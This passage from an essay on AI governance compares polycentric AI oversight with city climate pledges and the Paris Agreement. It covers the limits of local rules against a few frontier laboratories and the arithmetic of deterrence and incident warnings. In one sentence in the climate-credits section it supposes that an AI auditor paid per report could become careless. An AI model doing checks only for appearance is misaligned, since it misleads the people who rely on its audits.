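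Delays at each step add up. Assume that each of the 200 utilities has a 1% chance per day of setting off the same fault. If the warning arrives after 12 days, about 23 utilities will already have had an incident (200 × (1 − 0.99¹²) ≈ 23). If it arrives after two days, about four will have had one. The institute should therefore send a short provisional warning before it finishes its tests. It can't do this for every odd report, though, because utility staff will stop reading the warnings if too many are false alarms.

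### What happened to cities' climate pledges

Climate policy is the closest precedent for linking the global and local levels. By 2010 more than 1,000 American mayors had promised to cut emissions, and large cities around the world were comparing policies through the C40 network. Ostrom saw these efforts as signs that a polycentric system was emerging before an effective treaty existed.

She also described how such a system can go wrong. A factory may move to a place with weaker rules and pollute as much as before. Others may benefit from a city's efforts and do nothing themselves. Some chemical companies had a reason to produce more of a waste gas, because they could earn almost twice as much from destroying it for emissions credits as from selling the refrigerant whose production created it. Checks can also fail. One study of 93 projects that earned such credits found that, in most cases,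 the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge and spent only a few hours on each. An AI auditor paid per report could become just as careless.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 added a layer of national pledges above these local efforts. Each country sets its own target every five years and reports on its progress every two. A committee can help countries that fall behind but can't punish them. Cities are not parties to the agreement, although governments invited them to contribute. When Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the agreement, many American cities and states promised to keep working towards the agreement's goals.

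Cities have a mixed record of keeping their promises. Angel Hsu and colleagues studied more than 1,000 European cities in the Covenant of Mayors programme and found in 2020 that about 60% were on track to meet their targets for that year. That is encouraging, but cities that publish enough data to be studied are probably more committed than those that don't.

Results from the United States were worse. Samuel Markolf and colleagues studied the 100 largest American cities for the Brookings Institution in 2020. Only 45 had both set an emissions target and measured their starting emissions, and about two-thirds of the cities they could assess were behind schedule.

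A city may keep its promise to cut emissions without reducing the country's total. For example, a national law might limit power-plant emissions to 100 million tonnes a year and let the plants trade permits. If a city saves enough electricity to avoid 1 million tonnes, its power plant can sell the spare permits to another plant, which can then emit that amount instead, so the total stays at 100 million. Without the national limit, the city's saving would lower the country's emissions by the full 1 million tonnes.

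Takeshi Kuramochi and colleagues tried to account for such overlaps in ten large economies. They estimated that if cities, regions and companies kept all their pledges, emissions in 2030 would be about 4–5% lower than under national policies alone. This reduction would be useful but small, and the American results suggest that many of the pledges will fail.

Local AI rules can overlap with national ones in the same way. If national law already requires a supplier to test its benefits software for bias, a city adds little by asking for the same test, but more by testing the software in a language that the national test leaves out. But AI has no common unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide, so it would be much harder to add up what a thousand cities had achieved.

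### Whether local efforts can limit a few laboratories

The main objection to a polycentric approach is that only a few companies develop frontier AI. Every city can help limit climate change by reducing its own emissions, but cities don't train frontier models.

Climate efforts also add up in a way that limits on dangerous AI do not. If 999 out of 1,000 cities cut their emissions as planned, they achieve almost all of the intended reduction. If five out of six laboratories respect a safety limit, the sixth might still build the system the limit was meant to prevent. If each laboratory independently has a 90% chance of keeping to the limit, the chance that all six do so is only 53% (0.9 to the sixth power). Local improvements, such as better-run hospitals, would not raise that chance.

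Ostrom and colleagues claim that having many separate sets of rules makes it much less likely that all the resources in a region will fail together, not that any one resource becomes safer. This is a good reason to let hospitals try different rules for AI, since a mistake in one need not spread to the rest. Separate rules don't give this protection if a single mistake by one laboratory could harm people everywhere.

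Mengesha replies that lasting international systems often begin with a few willing members and grow as trust builds. Partial coordination also has some value from the start, because the members know what to expect from one another. In the water example, the American and British institutes could handle the next incident faster even if no other country joined them.

But trust may grow between the wrong parties. Utilities and testing institutes that exchange honest reports for years will learn to rely on one another, but this won't make OpenAI and Alibaba trust each other more. The climate record also gives reason for modest expectations. Cities had cooperated on climate for a decade before the Paris Agreement, but this doesn't prove that their work made the agreement possible, and global emissions were still higher in 2024 than in 2015.

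Mengesha also argues that an imperfect system now is better than a perfect one later, especially when institutions need time to learn. This is convincing as long as the imperfect system doesn't delay the better one. A government could point to its registry and contract templates as a reason not to pass a law. Mengesha recognises the related danger that organisations might treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation.

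Local reports could help a limit deter laboratories from racing. In the earlier illustration, a penalty of 4 deterred a laboratory only if the chance of punishment was above 25%. Detecting half of all breaches and acting on 40% of those gave a chance of only 20%. If reports from hospitals and utilities made the danger more visible to voters, and the authority then acted on 60% of detected breaches, the chance would rise to 30%, enough to deter a laboratory. But if no authority can impose a penalty, more reports make no difference to this calculation.

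Local reports would also reveal little about a model that a laboratory uses only internally. Enforcing a limit on such a model would depend on embedded evaluators, chip records and national inspectors. Ostrom noted that the cities and companies already cutting emissions would have to do much of the work under any climate treaty. Similarly, hospitals and utilities would have to carry out AI treaties that deal with incidents or public services, but they would have much less to do under a treaty that limited training.
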